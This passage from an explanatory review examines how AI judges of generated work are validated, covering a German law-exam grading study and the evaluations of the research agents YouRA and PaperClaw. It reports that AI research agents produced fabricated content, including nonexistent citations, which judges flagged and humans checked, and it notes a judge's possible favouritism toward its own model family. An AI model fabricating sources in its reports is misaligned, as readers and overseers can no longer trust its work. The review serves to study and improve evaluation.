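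Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) used this test in *BenGER* on answers to German law exams, which human graders mark very inconsistently. In an earlier study they cite, 23 people graded the same 15 answers, and the highest and lowest grades for an answer were on average 6.5 points apart on a scale that ends at 18. For their own test they used 45 answers to 15 tasks. People wrote a third of them alone and a third with AI help, and language models wrote the rest. Three of five reviewers graded each answer blind, and the person who had set the task also graded the answer.

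GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched three of the five blind reviewers on the human-written answers, which was enough to pass. The other four judges failed. Nagl and colleagues then used the task-setter's grade as the standard. GPT-5.4-mini again matched three of the five reviewers on human-written answers, but none on the generated ones. All six judges did worse on generated answers.

A judge that passes on human work can therefore fail on machine work with the same tasks and rubric, which is a good reason to calibrate on generated papers. But the study is too small to establish either result firmly. Each reviewer graded between 7 and 21 answers in a comparison, while the test's designers recommend 50 to 100. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate of 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. A small sample also makes the judge more likely to fail, because the judge has to show that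 it is close enough, and there were only 15 generated answers. The difference does have some other support, since GPT-5.4-mini's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the human scores on human-written answers and 0.64 on generated ones.

Even a judge that gave only middling scores might pass the test when graders disagree widely, so a developer should run the same test on a constant score and trust the judge only if it does clearly better than that constant. The test can also miss a bias toward one system, because it pools the errors on all the texts.

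### How two system papers tested their judges

In *YouRA*, Woo, Lee and Huang (2026) ran more of these checks than most developers do. YouRA is a research agent that keeps its hypotheses, failures and evidence in permanent files. They compared it with MLR-Agent and the second version of The AI Scientist on the ten paper-writing tasks from MLR-Bench, running each system with the same three Claude models. Four judges from different companies saw the papers, code, results and logs. Each judge compared each pair of papers in both orders, and a reversed verdict counted as a tie. YouRA won 72 comparisons with MLR-Agent, tied 33 and lost 15. Against The AI Scientist, it won 55, tied 38 and lost 27.

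Order effects are unlikely to explain these results. Since all three systems ran on Claude, a Claude judge's preference for its own model family should affect them about equally. Only YouRA also used a GPT model, as its controller, so the GPT judge could have favored it, but it was only one of four judges. A bigger limitation is that the 120 comparisons with each rival all come from the same ten tasks, so they provide much less evidence than 120 separate tasks would.

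The team also had people check 270 of the judges' flags for fabrication or similar errors. The checkers confirmed 75% of the flags overall, but only 52% of those for nonexistent citations. Confirmation rates were similar for the three systems. After removing the expected false alarms, the team estimated 317 real problems for YouRA, 298 for The AI Scientist and 429 for MLR-Agent. This correction does not account for problems the judges missed, because nobody searched the unflagged material. The true totals could therefore be higher, and the order of the systems could change.

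The quality scores have no such check. Woo and colleagues rely on the original validation of MLR-Bench's judge, which was done with different models, and they acknowledge that their own four judges still need validation against human reviewers. Experts could grade all 90 papers, or a random third of them, at a modest cost compared with the rest of the project.

The evaluation of PaperClaw is much weaker. In *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one Claude judge, which gave PaperClaw 7.0 out of 10 overall and the best rival 4.8. They took some useful precautions, such as putting every paper into the same template, removing the names of systems and authors, and telling the judge not to reward length. They also set the judge's temperature to zero to reduce random variation, which makes the scores more repeatable but no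 more accurate.

The choice of papers is a more basic problem than the judge. Apart from a simple baseline that the team generated, the papers were examples that each system's developers had posted on GitHub. Developers usually post their better results, and the papers covered different topics. PaperClaw's entry also came from the mode in which a person guides the system. Even a perfect judge's scores would have reflected differences in selection, topic and human help along with any difference between the systems.

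The comparison between PaperClaw's autonomous and guided modes has the same flaw, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge by calling the two papers "not a matched pair". They describe the modes as tied at 7.0 overall but list 6.5 for the autonomous one. They report no human grades, repeat runs or uncertainty intervals. A fair test would give every system the same topics, keep every paper it produced, and have experts grade a random sample before anyone looked at the judge's scores.
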